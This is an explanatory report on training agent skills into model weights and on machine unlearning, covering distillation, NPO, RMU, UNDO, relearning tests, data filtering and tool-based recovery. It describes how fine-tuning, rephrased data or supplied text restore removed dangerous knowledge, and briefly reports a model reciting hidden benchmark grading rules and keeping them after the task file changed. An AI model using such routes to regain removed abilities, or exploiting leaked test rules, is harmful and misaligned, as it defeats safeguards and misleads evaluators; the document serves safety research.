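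Training can be fast, but preparing the data can be expensive. Once the demonstrations were ready, context distillation took about 1.25 hours for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 19.1 hours for SKILL0. For the puzzle test, having a large model check and rewrite 2,281 demonstrations cost about $1,378. The classifier reduced this to $165, not counting the cost of developing it.

### What developers leave in files

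Some know-how changes too often to be well suited to training. Each new approval limit, for example, would require new demonstrations and another training run. Other know-how is private. A company that rents a shared model wouldn't want its refund limits in weights that its competitors also use. Several models can also use the same skill file, whereas a developer has to repeat the training for each model.

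SkillCore divides skills along similar lines. It trains general procedures into the weights and leaves private interfaces, system-specific instructions and task-specific information in files. But training in the general procedures made the models worse at using the files. This effect was drastic on 228 tasks that called for a task-specific skill, when the models were trained only on the edited trajectories.

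| Model | Untrained | Edited trajectories only | With some unedited trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 50.0% | 13.2% | 52.6% |
| 72 billion parameters | 65.4% | 7.0% | 65.8% |

The percentages show how often the model called a skill when it should have. Adding one trajectory with its skill intact for every four edited ones restored the habit of calling skills, but it reduced the improvement in the average grade from 54.4% to 42.8% for the smaller model and from 16.0% to 7.3% for the larger one.

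This should concern a company that relies on files to limit its agent. A model developer could train a public skill for handling customer complaints into its model, and the resulting agent might then stop opening the company's private file that contains the approval limit. The file would lose much of its influence even though nobody had changed it. The company should therefore repeat its adherence tests after a model update, even if none of its own skills were used in the training.

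*SKT* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains models to use external skills better, which leaves the know-how in readable text. It also describes a compromise called Skill-to-LoRA, which distils each SKILL.md into its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that a harness can load separately. A company could presumably remove an adapter as easily as it deletes a file, provided nobody merges it into the main weights. But reviewers couldn't read the adapter, just as they can't read the removable experts in FlexOlmo.

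### Internalization that nobody intended

Developers also train models on records of earlier sessions to make them better agents. If some of those sessions used written skills, the model might absorb the skills without anyone planning it.

A control experiment by Jinlin Liu and colleagues suggests that this can happen. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 773 successful runs of household tasks, then tested it without the skill file. The model completed 54.7% of the test tasks when the runs came from an agent without the file, and 71.5% when they came from an agent with the file and its text stayed in the training input. Removing the text from the input raised the score to 82.5%. Much of the benefit therefore carried over even when the text stayed in the input and nobody had tried to make the model work without it.

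The training method seems to affect how much carries over. With the full set of demonstrations and the skill left in the input, the same model reached 76.3% when training changed all its weights but only 51.8% with LoRA. On the shopping test, LoRA raised the score from 6.8% for the untrained model to only 11.0%.

In other experiments, models became more dependent on the text. The SKILL0 model that kept every file throughout training did much worse without them. When Yi Liu and colleagues left the skills in their training trajectories, the 8-billion-parameter model tried to call a skill in 44.5% of continuations, up from 16.7% before training. Its average grade still rose by 16.4%, while the larger model's fell by 11.7%. A model can apparently learn part of a procedure while also becoming more likely to look it up.

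Ordinary data processing could further encourage internalization. The text of a skill is one of many long blocks in a session log. A developer who cuts such blocks to shorten logs for training, but keeps the agent's later actions, is doing a crude form of context distillation. These studies don't establish whether any company has done this with its users' skills.

Evidence from a released model suggests that text can enter the weights without any public account of how, although this evidence concerns tests rather than skills. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) discusses Schaeffer and Räuker's audit of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that a program grades with hidden rules. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated hidden rules as if they were part of its instructions, which its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the auditors edited a task file to contradict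 such a rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying the original rule.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a smaller replication, in which an automatic judge found likely hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks for the newer model and one of 63 for the older. Some of these could be good guesses. In one task, the model listed the vocal ranges for four-part harmony, which it could have learned from a textbook. Guessing is a much less convincing explanation for the model's persistence after the file had changed.

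The same paper found that a base model from Baidu could write out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a public programming test, along with their reference solutions. Public skills are also text on GitHub, so a model could presumably memorize popular ones in the same way. The paper didn't test for memorized SKILL.md files, and reciting a skill would not prove that an agent could carry it out.

### After the file stops mattering

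Once a model has internalized a skill, deleting the skill file may not change its behavior. Removing the skills slightly raised the SKILL0 model's score. Editing the file may also fail: if the company raises its approval limit to 300 euros, an agent trained on the old limit may still ask for approval at 240. Kimi K3.1 Pro similarly kept applying a rule that its task file contradicted.

Training skills into the weights can also remove the readable account of what the model learned. SIRI discards its skills after training, and because the model wrote them, a person may never have reviewed them. SkillCore removes the skill's text from the trajectories it trains on. Unless the developer keeps the original skills, an auditor who asks why the agent always checks an invoice twice has no written skill to consult.

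A useful record would include the exact version of each skill, the demonstrations before and after editing, the rules for discarding demonstrations, and the resulting model version. It would still describe only what the developer tried to teach. Harness-Zero's student recovered some habits every time and others less than half the time, so the developer also has to measure what the model can do without the skill file. To remove an unwanted skill after training, the developer has to change the weights.

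Whoever trains the model therefore determines whether premise 5 holds. A company that trains its own model can keep its skills out of the training data, or at least record which ones went in. A company that rents a model can ask its supplier not to train on its sessions, but it usually can't inspect the training data to confirm that the supplier complied.

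## Removing an ability from the weights

Unlearning means changing a model's weights so that it loses an unwanted ability but keeps its others. According to premise 6, nobody can do this as easily or as reliably as they can delete a file.

Unlearning is meant to remove an ability from a model's weights. Developers more often train the model to refuse, but a differently worded prompt or further training can still bring the ability out.

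### The oracle model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) measure success by comparing the changed model with an oracle, a model trained on the same data as the original minus everything directly related to the unwanted ability, so that it never learns that ability. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the changed model is as incapable as the oracle, even after someone tries to restore the ability. The developer of a large commercial model would have to sort the whole training set and retrain from scratch to make an oracle, so the comparison is practical mainly in small experiments.

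Privacy researchers use a similar standard for a different task. Suppose a customer asks a developer to remove her emails from a model. Let D be the training data, D_f her emails, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to August 2026, call unlearning exact if

U(A(D), D_f) has the same probability distribution as A(D without D_f).

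The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data give different weights.

Nobody can write down such a D_f for an ability. A model may have learned how to issue refunds from accounting textbooks, forum posts and software manuals, and removing one customer's emails wouldn't affect that ability. Researchers therefore use a forget set of examples of the unwanted ability and a retain set of examples of what the model should still do. Neither has to come from the original training data. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set may omit some of the material the model learned from.

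### Three ways to change the weights

Most methods fine-tune the model on both sets at once, with one loss term for forgetting and another for retaining. They differ mainly in the forgetting term.

Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget set:

L = −L_forget + L_retain

Both terms on the right are the usual training loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The minus sign on the first term makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, while the second term keeps it good at the rest. But −ln p has no upper limit. Each time p falls to a tenth of its value, the loss on that token rises by another 2.3, so training rewards a fall from one in a million to one in ten million as much as a fall from a half to a twentieth. Lowering p when it is already tiny no longer changes the model's output on the unwanted subject,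 but it can damage everything else the model does.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, removes this incentive. It adapts a method for training models on people's preferences and treats every text in the forget set as a rejected answer. With r as the text's current probability divided by its probability in the original model,

L_NPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) · average of log(1 + rᵝ)

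Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training pushes log r down with a force of 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ), and β controls how quickly that force fades. With β = 1, the force is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the text is ten times less likely and 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. Under gradient difference, it would still be 1. Developers can add a retain term to NPO as well.

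Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, leaves the model's answers alone and scrambles the numbers it computes on the way to them:

L_RMU = Σ ‖h(t) − c · u‖² on the forget set + Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² on the retain set

h(t) is the model's internal representation of token t at a chosen layer, h₀(t) is what it was in the original model, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its size. When the model reads a passage about the unwanted subject, its later layers receive something close to noise. When it reads anything else, they should receive what they always did.

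In practice, removing dangerous knowledge can also reduce a model's general knowledge. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it on WMDP, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Accuracy on the computer-security questions fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also fell, from 65.1% to 52.8%.

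Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. After RMU, the model had 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted operations and 62% on the wanted ones. Another method, MaxEnt, trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on examples of the unwanted operations. It did better, with 1.3% accuracy on the unwanted operations and 80% on the wanted ones.

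### The relearning test

A low score after unlearning can mean that the ability is gone or that the model has learned not to show it. To tell these apart, a tester can fine-tune the model briefly on related data and measure how much of the ability returns. If unlearning only suppressed the ability, it returns after a little training, whereas a model that lacks the ability has to learn it as slowly as the oracle would.

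This test can mislead, because fine-tuning on the forgotten material may teach it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that reveal nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, split them into two groups, T and V, then fine-tuned the model on T and tested it on V. If the model's answers on V improve, the information must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

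They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three sets of facts it had learned in its original training. Each set had 628 questions in T and 157 in V. They applied gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, and considered only settings that cost at most 5% of the accuracy on retained material. Then they calculated

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same training.

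The rate was above 88% for every method. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. The model still did well on the forgotten dates after training on T, even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%.

Results differed for facts that the team had recently fine-tuned into the model, which were the birthdays of invented people. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate for these facts was below 35%. Since guessing alone gets some answers right, almost nothing may have come back. RMU's recovery rate stayed high even for these facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, a skill that somebody fine-tuned into a model might be easier to remove than one the model learned from public text, though a single set of birthdays is thin evidence for that.

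The test can prove that unlearning failed but not that it succeeded, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model. Uncovering the facts in T would then not help recover those in V. Deeb and Roger also point out that safety may not require complete removal, since information that is hard enough to recover could be harmless in practice. But it is difficult to know how hard recovery must be, particularly for open-weight models.

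The 88% figure dates from 2024. Since then, several teams have tried to explain why forgotten material returns so easily and to prevent it.

### Damaging the weights and copying the behaviour

Lee and colleagues began with an idealized case. They trained some small models on English and Korean text, where Korean was the unwanted ability, and others on the four operations of arithmetic, where multiplication and division were unwanted. For each setting, they also trained an oracle, a model trained without the unwanted material. Then they fine-tuned the original model until its outputs were almost indistinguishable from the oracle's on both the forget and retain sets.

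When the team fine-tuned both models on the forget set for up to 500 steps, the original model regained the unwanted ability much faster than the oracle, even though its unlearning had been perfect by any test of behaviour. Training the model's outputs, even towards exactly the right target, had left the ability in its weights.

A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the oracle's outputs, relearned the ability about as slowly as the oracle itself. It had picked up only what was in the oracle's outputs. This suggested a practical method for cases in which no oracle exists. The developer suppresses the unwanted ability by an ordinary method such as MaxEnt, then trains a fresh model to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. Developers also use this process, called distillation, to train skills into weights, but here it is useful because the new model fails to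 learn the suppressed ability.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so the team looked for something in between. Their method, UNDO, damages the suppressed model instead of discarding it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

θ stands for the weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α the extent of the damage. With α = 0.6, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. Distillation from the undamaged suppressed model then repairs the damage, but only for the abilities that model still displays. More damage made relearning slower and the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60–80% of the computing power and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

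Combining unlearning with distillation is much cheaper than retraining from scratch, but it would still be very expensive for a large model. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one to save running costs is an exception, because the unlearning step adds little to the cost of distillation.

UNDO did less well on a more realistic task. It slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original training set contained. They expect developers with more resources to get better results, which is plausible but untested.

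### What the usual methods change

Xiao and colleagues examined the model's internal representations to find out why relearning is easy. Each representation is a long list of numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the directions in which these lists vary most across a set of texts. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and reflect what many texts have in common, while many minor directions reflect what is particular to each text.

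Existing unlearning methods mostly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes in minor directions lasted much better. A simplified analysis of training leads the team to an approximate formula for the share of a change that relearning reverses:

recovery in direction k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T_r)

σₖ² is the variance along direction k, T_r is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If c · σₖ² · T_r is 3 for a dominant direction, the attacker recovers 95% of the change. Over the same number of steps, a direction with a hundredth of the variance gives 0.03, and the attacker recovers 3%.

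Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the representations before calculating the loss, which forces the changes into the minor directions. The team combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which disrupts the layers where models are thought to store facts. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the training updates. The table shows the results on WMDP's computer-security questions. For the relearning test, the team trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the other 20%.

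| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Unwanted knowledge | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The combination in the last row improves greatly on the methods Deeb and Roger tested, with almost no loss of general knowledge. On the biology questions, it scored 26.4% after relearning, barely above guessing. But CIR contributed most of the improvement, and MCU without it hardly helped. The authors emphasize the gap between the last two columns, which MCU narrowed from 17.0 to 5.7 points. About half of that narrowing came from a higher score before relearning rather than a lower score after it.

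In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied how a model relearns forgotten material from data that looks harmless. Earlier researchers had concluded that the material returns when the new data covers a related topic. Yoon and colleagues found that the earlier comparison had given more closely related data sets more training steps. With equal training, the advantage of related data largely disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text brought back about as much as text about the books.

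They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more. To test this, they used a Llama 2 model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made it forget ten of the authors, then tried to recover those authors' full names by training it on one of two datasets. The first contained other facts about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, in the same kind of sentence as the forgotten questions. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, which uses only the −L_forget term, training on the first dataset recovered none of the names, but training on the second recovered them within a few steps, even though it never mentioned the forgotten authors.

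This happened because unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard phrasing, "the full name of the author is", and had affected the names that follow it less. Training on the same phrasing with other names restored both the sentence and the old names. When the team had GPT-4o reword the questions in many ways before unlearning, the names didn't return after 50 unlearning steps. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to keep. Its ROUGE score, which measures how closely its answers about the other authors matched the correct ones, was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions.

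This experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the answers followed an unusually rigid template and the model had learned them by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that forgetting works differently for information learned that way. Still, the two 2026 papers agree that unlearning changes what the examples in the forget set have in common and leaves much of their particular content in place. A customer who fine-tunes a model on ordinary questions and answers could therefore undo the unlearning by accident, and a supplier that screens customers' training data for forbidden topics would not notice.

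*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviews gradient-based methods up to mid-2026 and finds none that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. It also concludes that the field's most common benchmarks, including WMDP, are good at detecting suppression but can't certify removal.

### Keeping the ability out during training

A developer who acts before training can try to build something like the oracle directly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some. A program first searched every document for terms from a list. The simpler version of the filter excluded any document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.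 In the other version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they scored no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology questions without answer choices to compare. The team then attacked them with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models resisted this better than any model with only a later safeguard, and the team estimates that they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the later safeguards but had no effect on the protection from filtering.

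O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot. An attacker who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get, and note that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its data sets and tests. Their models are weak by current standards, and they couldn't try every possible attack.

A filtered model can still use what it reads, which is the more important limit for this subject. When the team put a paper's abstract in the context window along with a question about it, the filtered models answered well. A skill file helps in the same way, so anyone who can write one can give the agent the know-how that filtering kept out of its weights, for as long as the file is open. The team found that another safeguard, circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's representations of dangerous material, could block this use of supplied text.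 No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

O'Brien and colleagues think it could be useful for a developer that keeps a model on its own servers to filter sensitive knowledge out of the weights, store it in a separate database and open the database only to trusted users. Supporters of written skills want something similar.

Filtering requires a decision about every document, and the model loses whatever useful material the rejected documents contained. The alternative is to train on everything but control where the learning goes. *FlexOlmo* did this with separate blocks of weights for each data owner. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a more general technique. In ordinary training, each example can change every weight. With gradient routing, the developer attaches a mask to the example that lets the update through to some parts of the network and blocks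 it from others. In its simplest form, the update to weight j from example i is

change in θⱼ = −η · mᵢⱼ · gᵢⱼ

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the weight would ordinarily change, η is the step size, and the mask m is 1 or 0. If text about dangerous viruses has a mask of 1 for a small reserved set of weights and 0 for the rest, the knowledge should collect in the reserved set, and the developer can delete that set after training.

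The original method masked the signals passing between layers, which still let some unwanted updates through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduces a successor, SGTM, that masks the updates to the weights themselves, as in the formula above. In a test of removing biology knowledge, SGTM balanced forgetting and retaining better than the original, which did about as well as a weak data filter but needed more computing power. Two looser versions of SGTM, which left some updates unmasked, kept more general knowledge but gave a worse overall balance than either of the data filters in the comparison.

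The strong version of premise 6, that nobody can remove know-how from weights, is therefore false. UNDO reduced a small model's ability to multiply nearly to the level of a model never trained on multiplication, and filtering had a similar effect for a whole field of biology. The weak version, that removal from weights costs more and fails more often, holds for most models in use. The methods available for those models are either easy to reverse, tested mainly on small models, or almost as expensive as retraining.

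### Facts and agent abilities

All the experiments above, apart from those with Korean and arithmetic, tested whether a model could answer factual questions or recall names. None tested whether an agent could still carry out a task that takes many steps and several tools. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP doesn't measure this. Deeb and Roger removed questions that depend on skill from their version of WMDP, because their test needs facts that are independent of each other. They give programming as an example of an ability their method can't assess. Someone who practises half the tasks in a programming course gets better at the other half, so an improvement on V would prove nothing. Xu and colleagues list the use of a particular tool among the things researchers have tried to remove, but an agent that breaks into computers needs much more than one tool.

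It's hard to guess which way the results would differ. Long tasks could make unlearning look stronger. An agent that completes each of 20 steps correctly 99% of the time finishes the whole task in 0.99²⁰ = 82% of attempts. If unlearning lowers the rate per step to 90%, the agent finishes only 0.9²⁰ = 12%. But this assumes that one mistake makes the whole task fail. A real agent sees error messages, tries again and looks things up, so it may work around a missing fact that would have led it to answer a multiple-choice question wrong.

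Abilities may also be harder to remove than facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. The know-how for attacking a computer system falls between the two. Some of it is specialized, but most of it is ordinary programming, networking and debugging, which the developer wants to keep. A forget set of successful attacks would therefore overlap heavily with a retain set of successful repairs.

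Until someone runs such tests, a low WMDP score after unlearning is evidence that the model is worse at answering certain questions, not that an agent built on it can't do the corresponding work. The design Lee and colleagues used for arithmetic could be extended to agents. A team would train a small model without any examples of the unwanted task and unlearn the task from an otherwise identical model. It would then give both models the same tools and practice, and compare how quickly each learns to complete the whole task.

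## Deleting files and unlearning compared

A company that wants to remove an ability from its agent can delete the skill file, have a developer change the model's weights, or do both. The table compares deleting the file with the unlearning methods developers can apply to an ordinary trained model.

| | Deleting a skill file | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| What it removes | One written source of know-how, with any limits in the same file | Part of what the model can do unaided |
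| Precision | Exact for the text, unpredictable for the ability | Approximate, and related knowledge often suffers |
| Cost | Minutes for the file, longer for a search for copies | From a short fine-tuning run to nearly the price of retraining |
| Side effects | Other tasks that used the skill get worse, and safeguards can disappear | General knowledge can drop, sometimes where nobody tests |
| Verification | A search for copies, and tests of the agent without the file | Tests of the agent, and relearning tests |
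| Ways to undo it | Restore, rewrite or download the file | Fine-tune the model, supply the missing text or go back to the old weights |
| Who can do it | Anyone with write access to every copy | Whoever holds the weights and can train them |

Cost clearly favours files. Precision seems to favour them too, but deletion is precise about text rather than ability.

Unlearning targets an ability directly, and it can sometimes isolate one fairly well. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) use "skill" to mean an ability such as solving mathematical problems or writing Python. They found that prompts calling for the same ability produce similar values inside the model, and one of their methods draws a boundary around those values to detect unwanted prompts. For most of the abilities tested, this reduced performance on the target ability by over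 80% and on other abilities by less than 10%, both in relative terms. But the method involves no training, so the know-how stays in the weights, and anyone who has the weights could presumably remove the detector.

Unlearning can also reveal what it removed. Xu and colleagues note that someone with both the old and new versions of a model can compare them and find traces of the removed material. If a developer releases a model and later replaces it with an unlearned version, anyone who kept the first can make this comparison. Malicious removal requests can also damage a model or strip out its refusals, so a developer that accepts requests has to check who is asking and what the change would do.

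Deleting a file is only somewhat easier to verify than unlearning. The company can search for copies of a file but can't search the weights for a procedure, and it still has to test the agent with either method.

Xu and colleagues suggest two figures for reporting how complete such checks are. The tester lists every route by which the removed material could still influence the agent. If all routes count equally, then

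tested share = routes tested / routes listed

passed share = routes that passed / routes listed.

Suppose the list contains the weights, the agent's memory, the old transcripts, the shared skills folder and an offline laptop. If the company tests everything except the laptop, and only the transcripts fail, then 80% of the list has been tested and 60% has passed. The laptop stays on the list because otherwise the company could improve its result by leaving out what it can't reach.

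### How a file can undo unlearning

Restoring a skill file reverses its deletion. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that supplying text to a model can also reverse unlearning, even if the unlearned model is identical to one retrained without the material.

In one example from research on unlearning, a model understands a tiger as a big, striped cat. The developer removes the concept of a tiger but leaves "cat", "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for other animals. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" too, which would damage what the model knows about zebras.

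The paper contains no experiments, and its argument holds only if the model keeps enough related knowledge to use the definition. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use an abstract supplied with the question, which is evidence for the argument. Unlearning may therefore achieve little if the agent can still open a skill for the same task.

### Studies of memory and weights together

A few researchers have tested removal from both a readable store and the weights of the same agent, but the store they used was the agent's memory rather than its skills.

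Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, used 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They took 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 that had been fine-tuned on the answers and tried to make each forget ten of the authors. They used three methods, gradient difference, NPO and KL minimization. The last of these keeps the model's predictions on retained material close to the original ones. They then tested the six resulting models alone, with a memory store, with a search tool for local author profiles, and with both.

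The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the correct answer)

The table gives this score, as a percentage, for the ten authors the models were supposed to forget. Before unlearning, Llama scored 49.8% and Qwen3 43.6%.

| Model and method | Weights alone | With memory | With memory and search |
|---|---|---|---|
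| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5 | 44.7 | 18.8 |
| Llama, KL minimization | 47.9 | 45.9 | 19.1 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 | 32.1 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3, gradient difference | 20.9 | 22.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3, KL minimization | 16.8 | 30.1 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 21.9 | 27.5 | 18.3 |

Memory raised the score in five of the six cases, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it can bring back answers that unlearning removed from the weights. The evidence is weak because it isn't clear that the memory contained those answers. According to a caption in the paper, it never contained them, but the description of the data suggests that it drew on profiles of all 200 authors.

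The scores fit the caption better. Memory raised the average by 21.9 points for the authors the models were supposed to remember, but by only about 4 points for the others. That smaller rise could have come from notes about similar authors, which might supply phrases common to many answers. The measure counts any shared word, even if the fact is wrong.

The low scores with search aren't evidence of better forgetting either. Adding search without memory roughly halved the average score for both groups of authors, and Qwen3 often returned an empty answer.

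A firmer result is that tests of the weights alone didn't predict how the complete agents ranked. With Qwen3, KL minimization produced the lowest score when the model worked alone and the highest when it had memory and search. That agent used the search tool on only 0.5% of the questions about the authors it was trained to forget, so search can't explain the reversal.

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines backflow, its term for removed material passing between memory and weights. Suppose the company clears its refund procedure from the agent's memory, but the model has already learned it. While helping a customer, the agent reconstructs the procedure from its weights and saves a note about it, which puts the procedure back in memory. Material removed from the weights can also return to them if an overlooked note in memory influences a session and a developer later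 trains the model on that session.

The method cleans the memory first and the weights second, so that training doesn't reintroduce leftover notes. A program tracks which summaries came from which memories. When someone deletes a memory, the program blocks its retrieval, removes anything that depended on it alone, and keeps items that have other sources. This avoids destroying useful notes, though a shared summary could still contain a trace of the deleted memory.

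For the weights, training minimizes

L = L_retain + λ · T² · KL(p_θ ‖ p_random)

L_retain is the usual loss on material the model should keep. The second term measures how far the model's predictions on the forget set, p_θ, are from those of an untrained model with random weights, p_random. λ sets the strength of forgetting, and T smooths the predictions. The aim is to leave the model uncertain about the removed material instead of confidently wrong.

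The team tested this on a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. In one experiment, the agent had to forget 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The last column of the table shows how accurately an attack used loss to predict whether a question had been in the model's training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Version | Forgotten questions correct | Test questions correct | Attack score |
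|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory changed | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights changed | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both changed | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Changing the weights caused most of the fall in accuracy. Cleaning the memory as well lowered accuracy by only another 1.3 points, about the normal variation between runs, but it made the attack less successful.

In a separate test, the memory returned all of the items before they were deleted and none afterwards. So the agent answered most of the questions correctly even though the items were gone from its memory. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a model that had never seen these questions would probably answer about nine in ten correctly from its general medical knowledge, as it did on the test questions. By that standard, the agent's 73% is too low.

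In the comparison, the two steps together hid the forgotten questions better than either did alone. The comparison doesn't measure how often backflow happens, and Wang and colleagues offer only a case study of it. They also acknowledge that their tracking may miss information that passes between agents through shared stores.

Both studies ask for information, and neither asks an agent to carry out a procedure, which it might piece together by trial and error.

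### Three cases

If U* is the unaided score after unlearning, the total reduction from deleting the file and changing the weights is

A − U* = (A − U) + (U − U*).

Deleting the file removes A − U, unlearning removes U − U*, and the agent keeps U*. The next table uses invented scores to show how these three amounts vary from case to case.

| Case | With the file (A) | File deleted (U) | File deleted, weights changed (U*) | Weights changed, file restored |
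|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private refund procedure | 90% | 10% | – | – |
| Common technique for finding weak passwords | 90% | 75% | 30% | 80% |
| Skill later distilled into the model | 90% | 85% | 25% | 80% |

In the first case, no model has seen the company's procedure, so deleting the file removes 80 of the 90 points, while unlearning has nothing specific to remove. A developer could try to remove knowledge of refunds in general, but that would harm ordinary accounting work and wouldn't protect the company's approval limits any better. The remaining 10 points come from general business knowledge. Leftover copies of the file could restore the other 80, as could an employee who remembers the procedure and types it into a message.

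In the second case, the model has already learned the technique from books and websites, so deleting the file removes only 15 points. Unlearning removes another 45, leaving 30%, though further training could restore some of what was removed. The agent can also regain most of the ability by opening a similar public skill. Even 30% is far too high for a dangerous ability, so the company would need to limit what the agent can access.

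In the third case, the procedure was private at first, and the model's unaided score was 10%. Then a developer trained the model on successful runs that had used the skill, and the unaided score rose to 85%. Deleting the file now lowers the score by only 5 points. Unlearning could lower it more, and Deeb and Roger's results give some reason to think that unlearning works better on fine-tuned material.

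A developer that kept the earlier weights can restore them, which is a better option. The unaided score returns to 10%, and deleting the file works as it did in the first case. But the model loses everything else it learned in the later training, and other models trained on its outputs may still have the procedure.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A company that runs an agent on its own servers controls the skills folder, the memory and the tools, so it can delete a skill for every user at once and stop them from installing another. Users can still paste instructions into a message, so Shumailov and colleagues argue that the company also has to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They don't expect filters to catch everything, because the same text can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another. A refusal can also help an attacker by showing which knowledge is valuable.

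If a company rents its model, it can delete the skill file, but only the supplier can change the weights, and the supplier may not know that the file exists. When removing a skill requires both steps, neither can complete the removal alone.

Developers have much less control over open-weight models, because users can add any file or tool and train the model further. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when users connect an unlearned model to search tools and databases. The unlearning targeted facts about public figures or the Harry Potter books. The table gives scores on the forgotten material, where lower is better.

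| Test | Original, no tools | After NPO, no tools | After NPO, with tools | After further training, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures, Qwen3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| Public figures, Qwen3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 15.8 |

With tools, the larger model scored almost the same after unlearning as before it (86.0 and 86.7). The team therefore added a second round of training with simulated tools. The model received +1 for refusing to answer a question about the forgotten subject, −0.5 for risky searching that found nothing, and −2 for revealing the answer. It was also rewarded for correct answers and useful tool calls on other subjects, so that it wouldn't refuse everything.

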